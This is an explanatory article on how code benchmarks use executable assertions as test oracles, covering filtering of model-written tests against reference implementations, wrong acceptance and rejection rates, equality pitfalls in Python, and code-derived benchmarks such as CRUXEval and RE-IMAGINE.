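# Executable assertions as automatic oracles for building and checking code benchmarks

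## What a code benchmark item contains and why a test needs an oracle

A code benchmark is a collection of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. The model reads a problem and returns a program. The benchmark then runs the program against tests prepared in advance, and the model gets credit if they all pass. Usually nobody reads the code, so a benchmark's score can be no more reliable than its tests.

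People wrote the early benchmarks by hand. *AetherCode* (2025), which presents a newer benchmark of 456 programming competition problems, reports that two of the best-known benchmarks, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974 problems), rely on handwritten tests. Language models now write much of this material. The usual safeguard, which takes little work, is to run each proposed test against a program that the builders believe to be correct and keep the test if it passes. The value of this check depends on what the test contains and where its expected answer comes from.

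### The parts of an item

An item is one benchmark problem together with everything a computer needs to grade an attempt at it. It has a statement, a reference implementation, tests, and a program that runs the tests. A very small item might have the statement "return the second largest number in a list" and the following code:

```python
# reference implementation
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]

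# tests
assert second_largest([3, 9, 5]) == 5
assert second_largest([10, 20, 30, 40]) == 30
```

The reference puts the numbers into a set, sorts them in ascending order and takes the second from the end.

The statement describes the solver's task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks that can take a model hours, the instruction is "the only specification the agent sees", and the same is true of most benchmark items. Contest statements are fuller than the one above. They specify the input and output formats, the permitted range of the data, and the time and memory limits, and they include worked samples. Contest organisers usually write them. The statements in *AetherCode* come from olympiads and university contests, and each was converted from PDF and proofread by hand.

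The reference implementation is the program that the item treats as correct, and the solver does not see it. It shows that the problem has a solution and gives the builders something to run their tests on. A contest setter or a benchmark author usually writes it. In benchmarks built from software repositories, it is the fix that a human developer made, known as the gold patch. Contest problems often come with many more programs. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of such a problem as a description, an official reference solution, pools of submissions known to be correct and incorrect, and a few public tests. Its dataset has on average about 309 correct and 594 incorrect programs per problem, which can be used to measure how good the tests are.

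Tests pair an input with an expected output, and their origins vary more than those of any other part of a benchmark item. APPS, another set of programming problems, took its tests from contest websites, while CodeContests made new ones by altering existing inputs. For AetherCode, an automated system generated a first batch, and 67 experienced competitors then wrote more tests to catch wrong programs that the first batch had missed.

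The benchmark's builders also supply the runner, the program that runs the tests. The runner in Terki, Innan and colleagues' *QTestBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating tests of quantum-computing code, works in a typical way. It first runs the test file on a trusted solution. If that run crashes or exceeds the time limit, the runner marks the file as unusable and stops. Otherwise it runs the whole file on each candidate program and accepts the program only if every test passes. For problems with several right answers, the runner needs a checker, a small program that checks whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with one stored string. Cai and colleagues found that a checker raised the share of correct programs accepted in every dataset they compared, though slightly more wrong programs were also accepted.

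A single model can produce all of this. *Meta-Task* (2026), a method for generating training tasks, prompts a model to produce a folder containing the instruction, the recipe for the computing environment, a reference solution hidden from the solver, the tests, and a script that runs them and writes 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The same model then validates the task by running its solution against its tests. This check is circular, so agreement between the solution and the tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

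### Assertions, oracles and the oracle problem

Each test in the small item is an assertion, a line of code that states a condition and raises an error when the condition is false. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey of the field from 1978 to 2012, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed that developers write assertions and separate testers check them. In a benchmark, the examiner writes the assertions instead, and the developer, here a language model, usually never sees them. The survey also notes that a true assertion shows only that the program behaved as intended at that point in that run.

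In the test `second_largest([3, 9, 5]) == 5`, any random generator can supply the list, but the 5 has to come from a source that can determine the correct answer. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced in DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015), he wrote that oracles can consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, or informal descriptions of the design and requirements. Barr and colleagues define the oracle more formally, as a partial function from a tester's actions on a system and the resulting observations to a verdict of true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may give no verdict for some inputs.

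Often no such source is available. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". The difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect output is called the oracle problem. Davis and Weyuker offered an early response, the pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program written independently by a different team, perhaps in another language. Testers can then compare the outputs of the two versions.

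An essay by DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, argues that Howden's definition reduced testing to "checking", the part that a machine can do by algorithm, and excluded exploration and learning. That is a fair complaint about software development, but a benchmark must grade thousands of programs without human involvement, and checking is the only part of testing it can automate. It therefore has to rely on oracles, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes as heuristic devices that are useful for making decisions but sometimes wrong.

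Language models have made test inputs easier to produce, but they have not solved the harder problem of producing correct expected outputs. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two models write complete tests, with both input and expected output, for 114 contest problems. On inputs where three accepted human programs ran and agreed, one model's expected output matched theirs 28% of the time and the other's 50%. Both models are small, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. But a model that gets half its expected outputs wrong cannot serve as an oracle without an independent check.

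### Where an oracle's authority comes from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) is a systematic review of 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one. Its analysis centres on the oracle's source of authority, meaning what one can point to in defence of a verdict when somebody challenges it. Mughal and Bilal distinguish this source from the oracle's form, such as an assertion, and from the mechanism that computes pass or fail, such as running the assertion or asking a model to judge.

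Their example is a function, `isLeapYear`. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. A tester runs the function on 1900 and it returns false. The table shows, for each of the seven sources, what could support the verdict "correct" and how many studies relied mainly on that source.

| Source of authority | What could back the verdict on 1900 | Studies |
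|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | The written leap-year rule | 35 |
| Implementation-derived | The present code, or its existing tests, give false | 17 |
| Model-parametric | A language model learned in training that 1900 was not a leap year | 17 |
| Human-elicited | A person supplies the criterion or the judgement for this test | 7 |
| Reference-differential | A separate leap-year program also returns false | 5 |
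| Regression from a prior version | The previous release returned false | 2 |
| Implicit-intrinsic | The call did not crash and returned a well-formed value | 0 |

Passing the check in the last row shows very little, since a function that wrongly returned true for 1900 would also pass. No study used this kind of oracle as the main source, although four used it as a supplement. An implementation-derived oracle treats the current code as correct, so it can catch later changes but not bugs already in the code.

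Two testers could write the identical line `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False`, one working from the written rule and the other from a model's memory. The computer runs both lines the same way and reports the same result, but only the first tester can cite the rule to justify the expected value. The assertion about 3, 9 and 5 is ambiguous in the same way, because its author may have worked out the 5 from the statement or run the reference solution and copied its output.

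Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle's source limits how far it can be trusted, and that for oracles based on another program, this limit depends on independence. They rank an independently developed reference highest, a comparison among existing implementations lower, and a consensus of programs generated by one model lowest. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates by source. They also concede that a defective specification can rank below a well-validated reference implementation. This matters for benchmarks because the specification may be a single English sentence, while the reference may have been in use for years.

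Of the 83 studies in the review, 52 compared the generated oracle with a known one, but only 13 planted faults in a program to see whether the oracle caught them. This is a gap because a benchmark depends on which programs its tests pass and fail, and a test's resemblance to a good test is weak evidence of that.

### Two error rates

A test suite, meaning all the tests of an item together, sorts programs into accepted and rejected, and it can err in both directions. A wrongly accepted program is incorrect and passes every test; papers on coding contests call it a false positive. A wrongly rejected program does what the statement asks and fails a test. Given pools of programs whose correctness is already known, each error has a rate:

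$$\text{wrong acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect programs that pass every test}}{\text{all incorrect programs in the pool}}$$

$$\text{wrong rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs that fail at least one test}}{\text{all correct programs in the pool}}$$

The two rates correspond to two logical properties, soundness and completeness, which Barr and colleagues define relative to the "ground truth", an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, so a wrong acceptance is a failure of soundness. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, so a wrong rejection is a failure of completeness. Barr and colleagues note that a test oracle cannot, in general, have both properties.

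The small item shows how both errors arise. The incorrect program `xs[-2]` returns the second-to-last number, so it passes the test on 10, 20, 30, 40, which is already in order. Another incorrect program, `sorted(xs)[1]`, returns the second smallest number. It passes on 3, 9, 5 because the second smallest of three different numbers is also the second largest. Together the two assertions reject both programs. If the expected value 5 were changed to 7, the suite would still reject both, but it would also reject every correct program. Its wrong acceptance rate on these two programs would be zero, which is perfect, while its wrong rejection rate would be 100%. An empty suite accepts every program, so its wrong rejection rate is zero and its wrong acceptance rate is 100%.

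Liang and colleagues therefore call the share of wrong programs rejected "meaningless" unless the share of correct programs accepted is reported too. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures test suites written by coding agents, partly by how many mutants (copies of a program with one small deliberate error) they catch. It leaves out of this score any test that fails on the reference solution, since a test that fails every program would catch every mutant. Terki and colleagues multiply the two shares by each other and by a 1 or 0 for whether the suite runs at all, so a zero in any factor gives a zero overall. By that measure, the best of five models scored 0.71 on one set of quantum tasks and 0.34 on another, although nearly all the generated suites ran. The 0.71 may be somewhat too high, because for those tasks the team chose as its trusted solution the human submission that passed the most generated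 tests.

Real datasets differ a good deal on the two rates. Cai and colleagues report the complementary shares (correct programs accepted, wrong programs rejected) for several versions of the tests for contest problems. Converted into error rates, some of their results are:

| Test set | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 18.48% | 14.82% |
| CodeContests+ (about 25 tests per problem) | 13.97% | 14.32% |
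| CodeContests+ (about 97 tests per problem) | 10.65% | 16.16% |
| HardTests | 10.83% | 31.94% |
| CodeContests-O | 9.11% | 10.63% |

HardTests does about as well as the larger CodeContests+ in the middle column, but it rejects nearly a third of the correct programs. CodeContests-O does best on both measures, but its builders refined its tests by running them on programs from the same pools, so its figures probably overstate how well it would do on new submissions.

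The two CodeContests+ rows also show the effect of adding tests to a suite. A program must pass every test, so each added test can only shrink the set of accepted programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the mean wrong acceptance rate from 8.27% to 2.11% and raised it for no problem, but a raw batch of generated tests could also make many verified-correct programs fail. Older work concentrated on wrong acceptances, or false positives. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, reports that adding tests and removing thinly tested problems reduced the dataset's estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

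Terki and colleagues give an example of each error on one task, a small quantum circuit that must return a number. One generated suite checked only that the required functions existed and never ran them on the official inputs, so circuits with wrong outputs passed. Another required numbers to match within 0.0001 and rejected a human solution that the benchmark's own checker accepts. The instructions to the models explain much of this, since they asked for a structure-only suite in the first case and set that tolerance in the second.

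*AuraForge* (2026) sorts 179 wrong verdicts in security testing by cause. Human-written test suites produced 136 and machine-written suites 43. A test can give a wrong verdict when its writer treats one example as the whole requirement. A test built around the exact lines of one fix fails other correct fixes, and a test built around the one attack described in a security advisory passes a program that blocks only that attack.

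*AetherCode* reports zero for both rates on more than 30,000 collected human-written programs. This result applies only to those programs, and the experts had written tests specifically to make the incorrect ones fail. A second team of contest veterans therefore reviewed every problem's tests by hand, with particular concern for problems with fewer than 50 incorrect programs. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" also need an oracle. In contest data they record a platform's verdict, as Liang and colleagues point out, and the platform reaches that verdict by running tests. When a program labeled "correct" fails a new test, the test may be wrong, or the program may have a bug that the platform missed.

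## How running an assertion against the reference filters candidate tests

When a program fails a test, either may be wrong. Benchmark builders who filter tests by execution treat the reference implementation as correct and discard every assertion that fails on it. This usually takes a fraction of a second per assertion and needs no human review. It removes many bad tests, but it can detect only conflicts with that one implementation.

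### The procedure

The builder starts with a reference implementation and a list of candidate assertions, usually from a language model, and handles each candidate like this:

1. Parse it. Discard it if it is not valid code.
2. Start a fresh, isolated process with a time limit, load the reference, and run the assertion, which compares the returned value with the expected one.
3. Log the outcome: a pass, a false comparison, some other error, or a timeout.
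4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
5. Keep the assertion if every run passed. Otherwise discard it.

A bare version in Python:

```python
import ast, subprocess, sys

def outcome(reference, assertion, seconds=5):
    try:
        ast.parse(assertion)
    except SyntaxError:
        return "syntax error"
    try:
        run = subprocess.run(
            [sys.executable, "-c", reference + "\n" + assertion],
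            capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=seconds)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        return "timeout"
    if run.returncode == 0:
        return "pass"
    return "false comparison" if "AssertionError" in run.stderr else "other error"

def keep(reference, assertion, runs=3):
    return all(outcome(reference, assertion) == "pass" for _ in range(runs))
```

Running each test in a fresh process keeps variables changed by one test from affecting the next. Files that a test writes to disk will still be there for the next one unless the builder gives each run its own temporary directory or its own container, a sealed-off environment that often has no network access. The time limit stops the run if the reference loops forever on an input its author never considered.

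Repeated runs catch flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although the code hasn't changed. If a flaky assertion passes a single run with probability $p$, it passes $k$ independent runs with probability $p^k$. An assertion that passes half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three runs in a row. One that passes 99% of the time has a 97% chance, so a few repeats remove most assertions that fail often but miss most that fail rarely.

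*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) applies this filter to tests for 200 tasks in which a model must rebuild an existing program, such as the database SQLite, without seeing its source code. An agent (a language model that can run commands) wrote most of the tests, and the team discarded any that did not pass consistently on the original program. To guard against near-empty assertions, the team also discarded tests that passed on a dummy program. *TestSuiteBench*, which builds on the same programs, runs each generated suite three times on the reference and drops tests whose result changes. Its builders had already cut the reference suites by 5.7% on average by removing tests that were flaky, needed the internet or used too many resources.

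### Six candidate assertions

Suppose a model proposes six assertions for the item from the previous section, whose statement is "return the second largest number in a list" and whose reference is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`.

| Candidate | What happens on the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | Returns 2 | Kept |
| `assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 9` | Returns 7 | Discarded |
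| `assert second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3` | Returns 3 | Kept |
| `assert second_largest([7]) == 7` | Raises an error, as there is no second element | Discarded |
| `assert second_largest([8, 6, 7] == 7` | Never runs, as a bracket is missing | Discarded |
| `assert second_largest([2, 1]) in (1, 2)` | Returns 1 | Kept |

Three candidates pass the filter, but only the first belongs in the benchmark as it stands. The third depends on how duplicates are treated, which the statement doesn't specify. A solver who reads "second largest" as the second item in descending order would write `sorted(xs)[-2]`, get 5 for the list 5, 5, 3, and fail. The reference removes duplicates because its author happened to use a set, and the filter has accepted a test that requires every solution to do the same. The sixth candidate is true but nearly useless, since a program that returns the largest or the smallest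 number also passes it.

All three discards were correct. The expected value 9 was wrong, and the missing bracket was a typo. The list containing only 7 has no second largest number, so no test should use it, and the item needs a precondition (a condition that every input must meet) to exclude it. A model that sees the error message may "repair" this candidate into a test that expects the error. The repaired test would pass on the reference, but it would require every solver's code to crash in the same way.

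### Why model-written tests fail when run

Wrong expected values are the main problem in generated tests. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had three models write tests for the HumanEval problems and ran them on the benchmark's own solutions. Of the 151 errors they counted, 64.9% were failed assertions, 15.9% were indentation or syntax errors, and about 19% were other runtime errors, such as a missing dictionary key or an undefined name. All the indentation errors came from Amazon Q, which often left test functions unfinished.

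Each model wrote one set of tests from the problem's description and another from its code. The published percentages convert to 41 failed assertions for the tests written from descriptions and 57 for those written from code. Seeing the code evidently did not make the models good at predicting its output, which requires working through the program step by step.

These models are old, but later studies find the same problem. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about four in five generated tests compiled and about half failed when run, apparently mostly because of wrong expected values. The share of usable tests varies widely with the model and the task. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) report shares from 35% to 73% for two models on two benchmarks. The coding agents in *TestSuiteBench*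 did better, with 74% to 96% of their tests passing on the reference.

Part of that success came from unusually detailed specifications. When *TestSuiteBench* replaced its own specifications with the developers' documentation for 30 of the programs, the share of one agent's tests that passed fell from 86.7% to 75.4%. The rate of failures per test that it attributed to missing information tripled. A one-sentence statement like the one in the small item leaves a test writer even more to guess.

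A failed assertion, unlike a syntax error, doesn't show whether the code or the test is wrong. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) explains how a failed assertion differs from a crash. A crash breaks a rule of the programming language, so the interpreter, the program that runs the code, can detect it without knowing what the programmer wanted. A function that adds up the odd numbers when the task asked for the even ones breaks no such rule, so it runs without an error and returns the wrong total. Only the test's expected value exposes the mistake. If that value is doubtful, nothing else in the run can show whether the function is correct.

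Builders should log why each candidate test failed. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) sorts failures into tests that do not compile, tests that crash or run out of time, and tests whose expected result disagrees with the reference. The last group deserves the most attention, and its log entries should include the value the reference returned. An entry such as "expected 9, got 7" lets a reader resolve the disagreement in seconds, without running everything again.

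### Checked answers and recorded answers

An expected value can enter an assertion in two ways. A checked answer comes from the test's writer, who works it out from the statement, and the filter keeps it only if the reference returns the same value. For a recorded answer, the builder runs the reference and stores what comes back:

```python
x = [4, 9, 7]
print(f"assert second_largest({x}) == {second_largest(x)}")
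# prints: assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7
```

Recording is attractive because it saves good inputs. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and makes the call, and an oracle. The second candidate above has a good prefix, since 4, 9, 7 is an unsorted list of three different numbers, but its oracle is wrong, so the filter discards both the prefix and the oracle. Recording keeps the list and replaces the 9 with 7.

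But a recorded assertion passes by construction, because it is checked against the same program that produced the 7. If a bug had made the reference return 4, the builder would have stored 4, and the filter would still have kept the test. Recording therefore ensures that every expected value agrees with the reference, but it provides no evidence that the reference is correct. Running the assertion afterwards can reveal only that the reference gives different results on different runs, or that the comparison is faulty.

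In one *TestSuiteBench* experiment, an agent was given the reference program to run in addition to the specification, so that it could look up expected values. The share of its tests that passed on the reference rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the tests were hardly any better at catching wrong programs, with the share of mutants caught rising only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

Recording the original program's outputs is defensible for *ProgramBench*, because the task is to reproduce that program and the solver may run it as often as it likes. *ProgramBench* openly treats the program as the complete specification, so the solver must reproduce any quirks in its output too. The same recorded outputs cause trouble when the solver has only a written statement. *TestSuiteBench* turned tests for these programs into written specifications and found 20 that included the exact source line where the original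 program crashed, such as "panicked at src/main.rs:24:40". An independently written program can't be expected to crash on the same line of the same file, so the team removed these requirements by hand.

Many test generators show the model the failure message and let it try again. If the model reads "expected 9, got 7" and changes its 9 to 7, the expected value becomes a recorded answer, copied from the reference's output, instead of a checked one. The finished test looks exactly like a test whose writer got 7 right the first time, so a builder who wants to know how much checking took place has to store the first expected value along with the final one.

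### Traps in the comparison

The filter also depends on what the programming language counts as equal. In Python, the `==` sign gives some surprising results:

```python
0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 == 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1   # False
float("nan") == float("nan")         # False
True == 1                            # True
list({"a", "b"}) == ["a", "b"]       # differs from one process to the next
```

Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. The first sum comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and the second as 0.6. The filter may therefore discard a correct test with an expected value of 0.6 if the reference adds from left to right. A test with an expected value of 0.6000000000000001 does more damage, because it passes the filter and then rejects correct programs that add in another order. Tests can avoid both problems by accepting any value within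 a small tolerance, which the builder has to choose to suit the problem. Yang and colleagues searched their 200 tasks for outputs that might depend on such details. They identified five programs at risk, including a calculator and a molecular-dynamics simulator, but found no tests in those five that relied on implementation-dependent numbers.

NaN, short for "not a number", is the value that many numerical operations return when a result is undefined. Under floating-point rules, it does not equal anything, including itself. An equality assertion that expects NaN therefore fails even when the reference returns NaN, and the filter discards a correct test. Recording the reference's output as the expected answer does not help, because the same comparison fails. The recorded assertion may also raise an error before the comparison runs, because Python prints the value as `nan`, which is not a built-in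 name. Builders need a separate check for NaN, such as `math.isnan`.

Python treats True as equal to 1 and False as equal to 0. Suppose a function should count the matches in a list, but a faulty version returns True if there is at least one match and False otherwise. The faulty version passes every test whose expected count is 0 or 1. Comparing types as well as values catches this error, but may reject a program that returns 2.0 where the problem statement asks only for a number.

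Sets have no fixed order, so a function that converts a set to a list can return its elements in any order. Python normally changes the order of strings from one process to the next, so a test that compares against a recorded list may fail on its second run. Repeating the test within a single process would miss this, which is another reason to start a new process for each run. Small integers tend to come out in the same order every time, so the test passes every repetition but then rejects correct programs that list the same numbers in a different order. If the problem statement doesn't specify an order, the test should sort both lists before comparing them.

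Functions that alter their arguments cause a subtler problem. Suppose the reference were written like this:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    xs.sort()
    return xs[-2]
```

The reference sorts the caller's list in place. If a builder runs it on `[3, 9, 5]` and then records the input and the result, the stored assertion will be `second_largest([3, 5, 9]) == 5`. The filter keeps this assertion because it is true. But the list is now in order, so the incorrect program `xs[-2]` from the previous section passes, although it would have failed on the original list. Copying the input before each call prevents this.

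### When the reference and the assertion disagree

Suppose the statement does determine the right answer for a given input. The reference may return that answer or a wrong one, and so may the writer of the assertion, which makes four cases:

| | Assertion right | Assertion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | Kept, correctly | Discarded, correctly |
| **Reference wrong** | Discarded, along with evidence of the faulty reference | Discarded if the two wrong values differ, kept if they coincide |

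A faulty reference for the small item illustrates the whole bottom row. If `xs[-2]` replaces the reference, it returns 9 for the list 4, 9, 7, so the filter now keeps the second candidate, which has the wrong expected value. The filter discards a correct assertion that expects 7, because that assertion fails. The first candidate, on 1, 2, 3, still passes, so its result doesn't reveal the change.

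Some arithmetic shows what the filter contributes. Let $r$ be the probability that the reference is right on an input, $w$ the probability that the writer is right, and $c$ the probability that two wrong answers coincide. If the two make their errors independently, the probability that a kept assertion is right is

$$\frac{rw}{rw + (1-r)(1-w)c}$$

With invented but plausible values of $r = 0.95$, $w = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$, 99.7% of the tests that pass the filter are correct. Answers recorded from the reference would be correct 95% of the time, the same as the reference itself. A writer who errs on two inputs in five therefore still provides a useful check, provided that the writer's errors are independent of the reference's. That assumption is hard to defend when one model writes both the assertions and the reference. The filter discards about 43% of the candidates in this example, and the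 reference is wrong in roughly one in nine of those discards.

These discards look like all the others in the log, which records that two values differ but not which one is wrong.

### What the discarded tests contain

Developers of test generators had to decide what to do with failing tests before benchmark builders did, and most chose to discard them. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a system that adds tests to the company's existing code. Without an oracle, it cannot determine whether a failing test has exposed a bug or contains a wrong assertion, so it discards any test that does not pass on its first run. The remaining tests can be used for regression testing, where this rule is reasonable because the company wants to know when later changes alter how its software behaves.

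Like every oracle derived from an implementation, this filter misses bugs already in the code. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, ran tools including Codium CoverAgent and CoverUp on buggy code written by people. The tools rejected tests that revealed the bugs and kept tests that asserted the buggy behavior. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls this narrow focus on regressions the "Regression Only Trap".

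Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how much each side of the filter gets wrong when the code is faulty. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the faulty code and wrote a test for it, with up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers also kept the last attempt when it still failed, which an ordinary generator would have thrown away. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct version. Added up over the three projects, their counts are:

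| | Passes on the correct version | Fails on the correct version |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty version (an ordinary filter keeps it)** | 8,545 | 2,482 |
| **Fails on the faulty version (an ordinary filter discards it)** | 626 | 4,763 |

More than a fifth of the tests in the top row assert the faulty behaviour. In a benchmark, each of these would reject programs that satisfy the problem statement. In the bottom row, 626 of 5,389 tests (about 12%) were correct and would have exposed the fault, with the proportion ranging from 11% to 14% across the three projects. The other 4,763 failed on both versions. Only 249 of those failed because the test file would not load. The rest ran and then failed, which is consistent with wrong expectations being the main problem.

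Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault required the program to raise an error. In one case from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call crashed, and the generated test required that crash. The same "repair" could have happened with the list containing only 7.

The experiment is harsher than most benchmark construction. Every program was faulty, and the model saw the faulty code while writing its tests and was pushed to make them pass. A test writer who sees only the problem statement should reproduce fewer of the reference's faults. The 12% figure also depends on the code having a fault. In an ordinary test-generation workflow, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found only 29 cases among 13,001 tests in which a test failed on a new change to the code and passed on the previous version.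 Most changes are correct, so most failures come from faulty tests. Reading the discarded tests may therefore reveal almost nothing about a contest reference that has held up through years of use, but it is much more likely to reveal a fault in one that a model wrote recently.

Becker and colleagues also tried to use such failures, building generators to produce tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. They used rules and language models to screen out false alarms, which typically came from a broken test runner, badly built stand-ins for other parts of the system, or a test that required a particular order of entries. The team reported 41 of the most promising failures to engineers, who confirmed 8 as real bugs, 4 of them serious. The engineers first received a short description of the change in behaviour and were asked whether it was intended. They did not have to read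 any test code at this stage and could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes.

If the reference returns 7 for the list 4, 9, 7 and the test's writer expected 9, a benchmark builder could check which answer the problem statement supports. That requires keeping the failed candidates. In *TestMap*, Leary, Hanuska and Brown (2026) describe a prototype for C# projects that stores each generated test with its failures and attempted repairs. They say a failure may indicate a wrong expected value, missing context, ambiguous behaviour, or a defect in the program. They have not yet studied whether the prototype helps developers make better decisions.

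During construction, *TestSuiteBench* used generated tests that failed on the reference to improve its specifications. A model judged whether the test or the specification was at fault for each failure, and an agent rewrote the faulty parts of the specification. This process was repeated until fewer than 5% of the failures were traced to the specification. It made the specifications clearer, but always corrected them to match the reference. *TestSuiteBench* acknowledges that its specifications, tests and mutants all inherit the reference's bugs.

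## Generating new items from code

Because the filter misses bugs in the reference implementation, some builders start from the code and write the question to fit it. In the simplest version, the solver sees the code and has to work out what it does, so the code cannot be wrong. But a benchmark of programming skill has to hide the code and describe it in words, which can be wrong or incomplete.

### Items in which the code is the whole question

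Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and the output that the function returns for it. Hiding the output gives one task and hiding the input gives another. Both are assertions with a gap. One item, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```python
def f(s):
    return s.rstrip("a").rstrip("e")

assert f("xxxxaaee") == ??    # output prediction
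assert f(??) == "xxxxaa"      # input prediction
```

The method `rstrip` removes every copy of a given letter from the end of a string. The first call removes trailing a's, but the input, "xxxxaaee", ends in e, so nothing changes. The second call removes both e's and leaves "xxxxaa". OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the two calls were reversed. To grade an answer, the runner inserts it into the gap in the assertion and executes the line.

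An older open model, Code Llama 34B, wrote all the functions. Each prompt was a request for a function that used one of 69 built-in Python methods for strings, dictionaries and lists, plus five test inputs for the function. Each prompt also contained two worked examples, which varied to keep the results diverse. This produced 102,000 functions, and running them gave 489,306 input-output pairs.

Gu and colleagues then discarded nearly all of this. Some of their filters kept the recorded output reliable by removing code with syntax errors and runs that crashed or took more than two seconds. They also tried to detect and remove functions that used randomness, depended on the order of a set, imported other modules or had side effects.

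Other filters were meant to keep items easy enough for a good programmer to answer in about a minute without writing anything down. A function had to be 75 to 300 characters long and use all its arguments. It could not contain floating-point arithmetic, true division or exponentials. Any other operation on integers needed at least one operand no larger than 3, and operations on strings and lists needed one no longer than 3. Banning floating-point arithmetic also avoids the rounding errors that affect equality tests.

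To find out how small the benchmark could be, the team drew random subsets of various sizes from about 1,700 samples and checked whether the models' ranking stayed the same. They chose 800 items, fewer than 1% of the functions Code Llama had written. At that size, the choice of items adds noise of about 1.5 percentage points to a model's score, and the randomness in the model's answers adds about 0.2.

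A wrong answer key is nearly impossible for an output-prediction item, because the item has no problem statement apart from the code. The task is to predict what `f` returns, and the answer key is recorded by running `f`. A buggy or pointless function therefore works as well as any other. The model that writes the items need not be able to answer them. For example, Code Llama 34B got only 46% of the output items right.

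The remaining risks are technical. The filters may have missed a source of randomness, or a function may behave differently in another version of Python. The runner also compares answers with `==`, so `True` passes when the function returns 1.

Input prediction can be graded by running the assertion, without an answer key. Many inputs can produce the same output, and any of them is correct. To fill the gap in `f(??) == "xxxxaa"`, GPT-4 proposed "xxxxaae", which has one e fewer than the original input. The assertion holds, as it would for "xxxxaaeee", but a runner that required the stored input would reject both answers. The stored input still proves that a solution exists. A solver can't copy the output into the gap here, because `f("xxxxaa")` returns "xxxx".

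In early 2024, GPT-4 got 67% of the input items and 63% of the output items right at the first attempt, and 75% and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so these scores are out of date. Gu and colleagues anticipated this and pointed out that the same recipe can produce harder items. But however hard the output items are, a solver that can run Python can get every answer by executing the function, so output prediction measures reasoning only if the solver has to work without tools.

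One comparison remains more useful than the scores themselves. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B trained further on data from OpenAI's models. That training raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but it did no better than the original on CRUXEval. Generated items can evidently reveal differences that HumanEval's handwritten problems do not.

### Altering the code and running it again

Later models may be trained on a public benchmark and may then recall its answers instead of working them out. If a question consists only of code, the benchmark's builder can make a new question by changing the code and running it to get the new answer.

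*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) did this to the CRUXEval functions. Its program makes one of five kinds of change: it replaces an operator with its opposite, replaces a string with random characters of the same length, changes a number by at most 10, swaps the branches of a conditional, or sends a function call through a new wrapper function. If the altered code runs without an error and returns a value within five seconds, that value becomes the new answer. For example, changing the "e" in the function above to "k" makes `f("xxxxaaee")` return "xxxxaaee", so a solver that has memorised "xxxxaa" gets the item wrong.

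Software testers make similar changes to produce mutants, and they count each change as an error. Here, every altered program that runs is a new item rather than an error, because no statement specifies what the code should do.

Xu and colleagues either showed models the altered code or showed them the original code followed by a change to imagine. Accuracy fell in both cases, and it fell further when the models had to imagine the change. Xu and colleagues take the drop on directly altered code as a strong indication of memorisation, since the changes hardly affect a program's length or running time. Memorisation is probably part of the explanation, but the altered programs are also odder than the originals, with random characters in place of words and branches the wrong way round. Models may do worse on odd code even if they have never seen any version of it.

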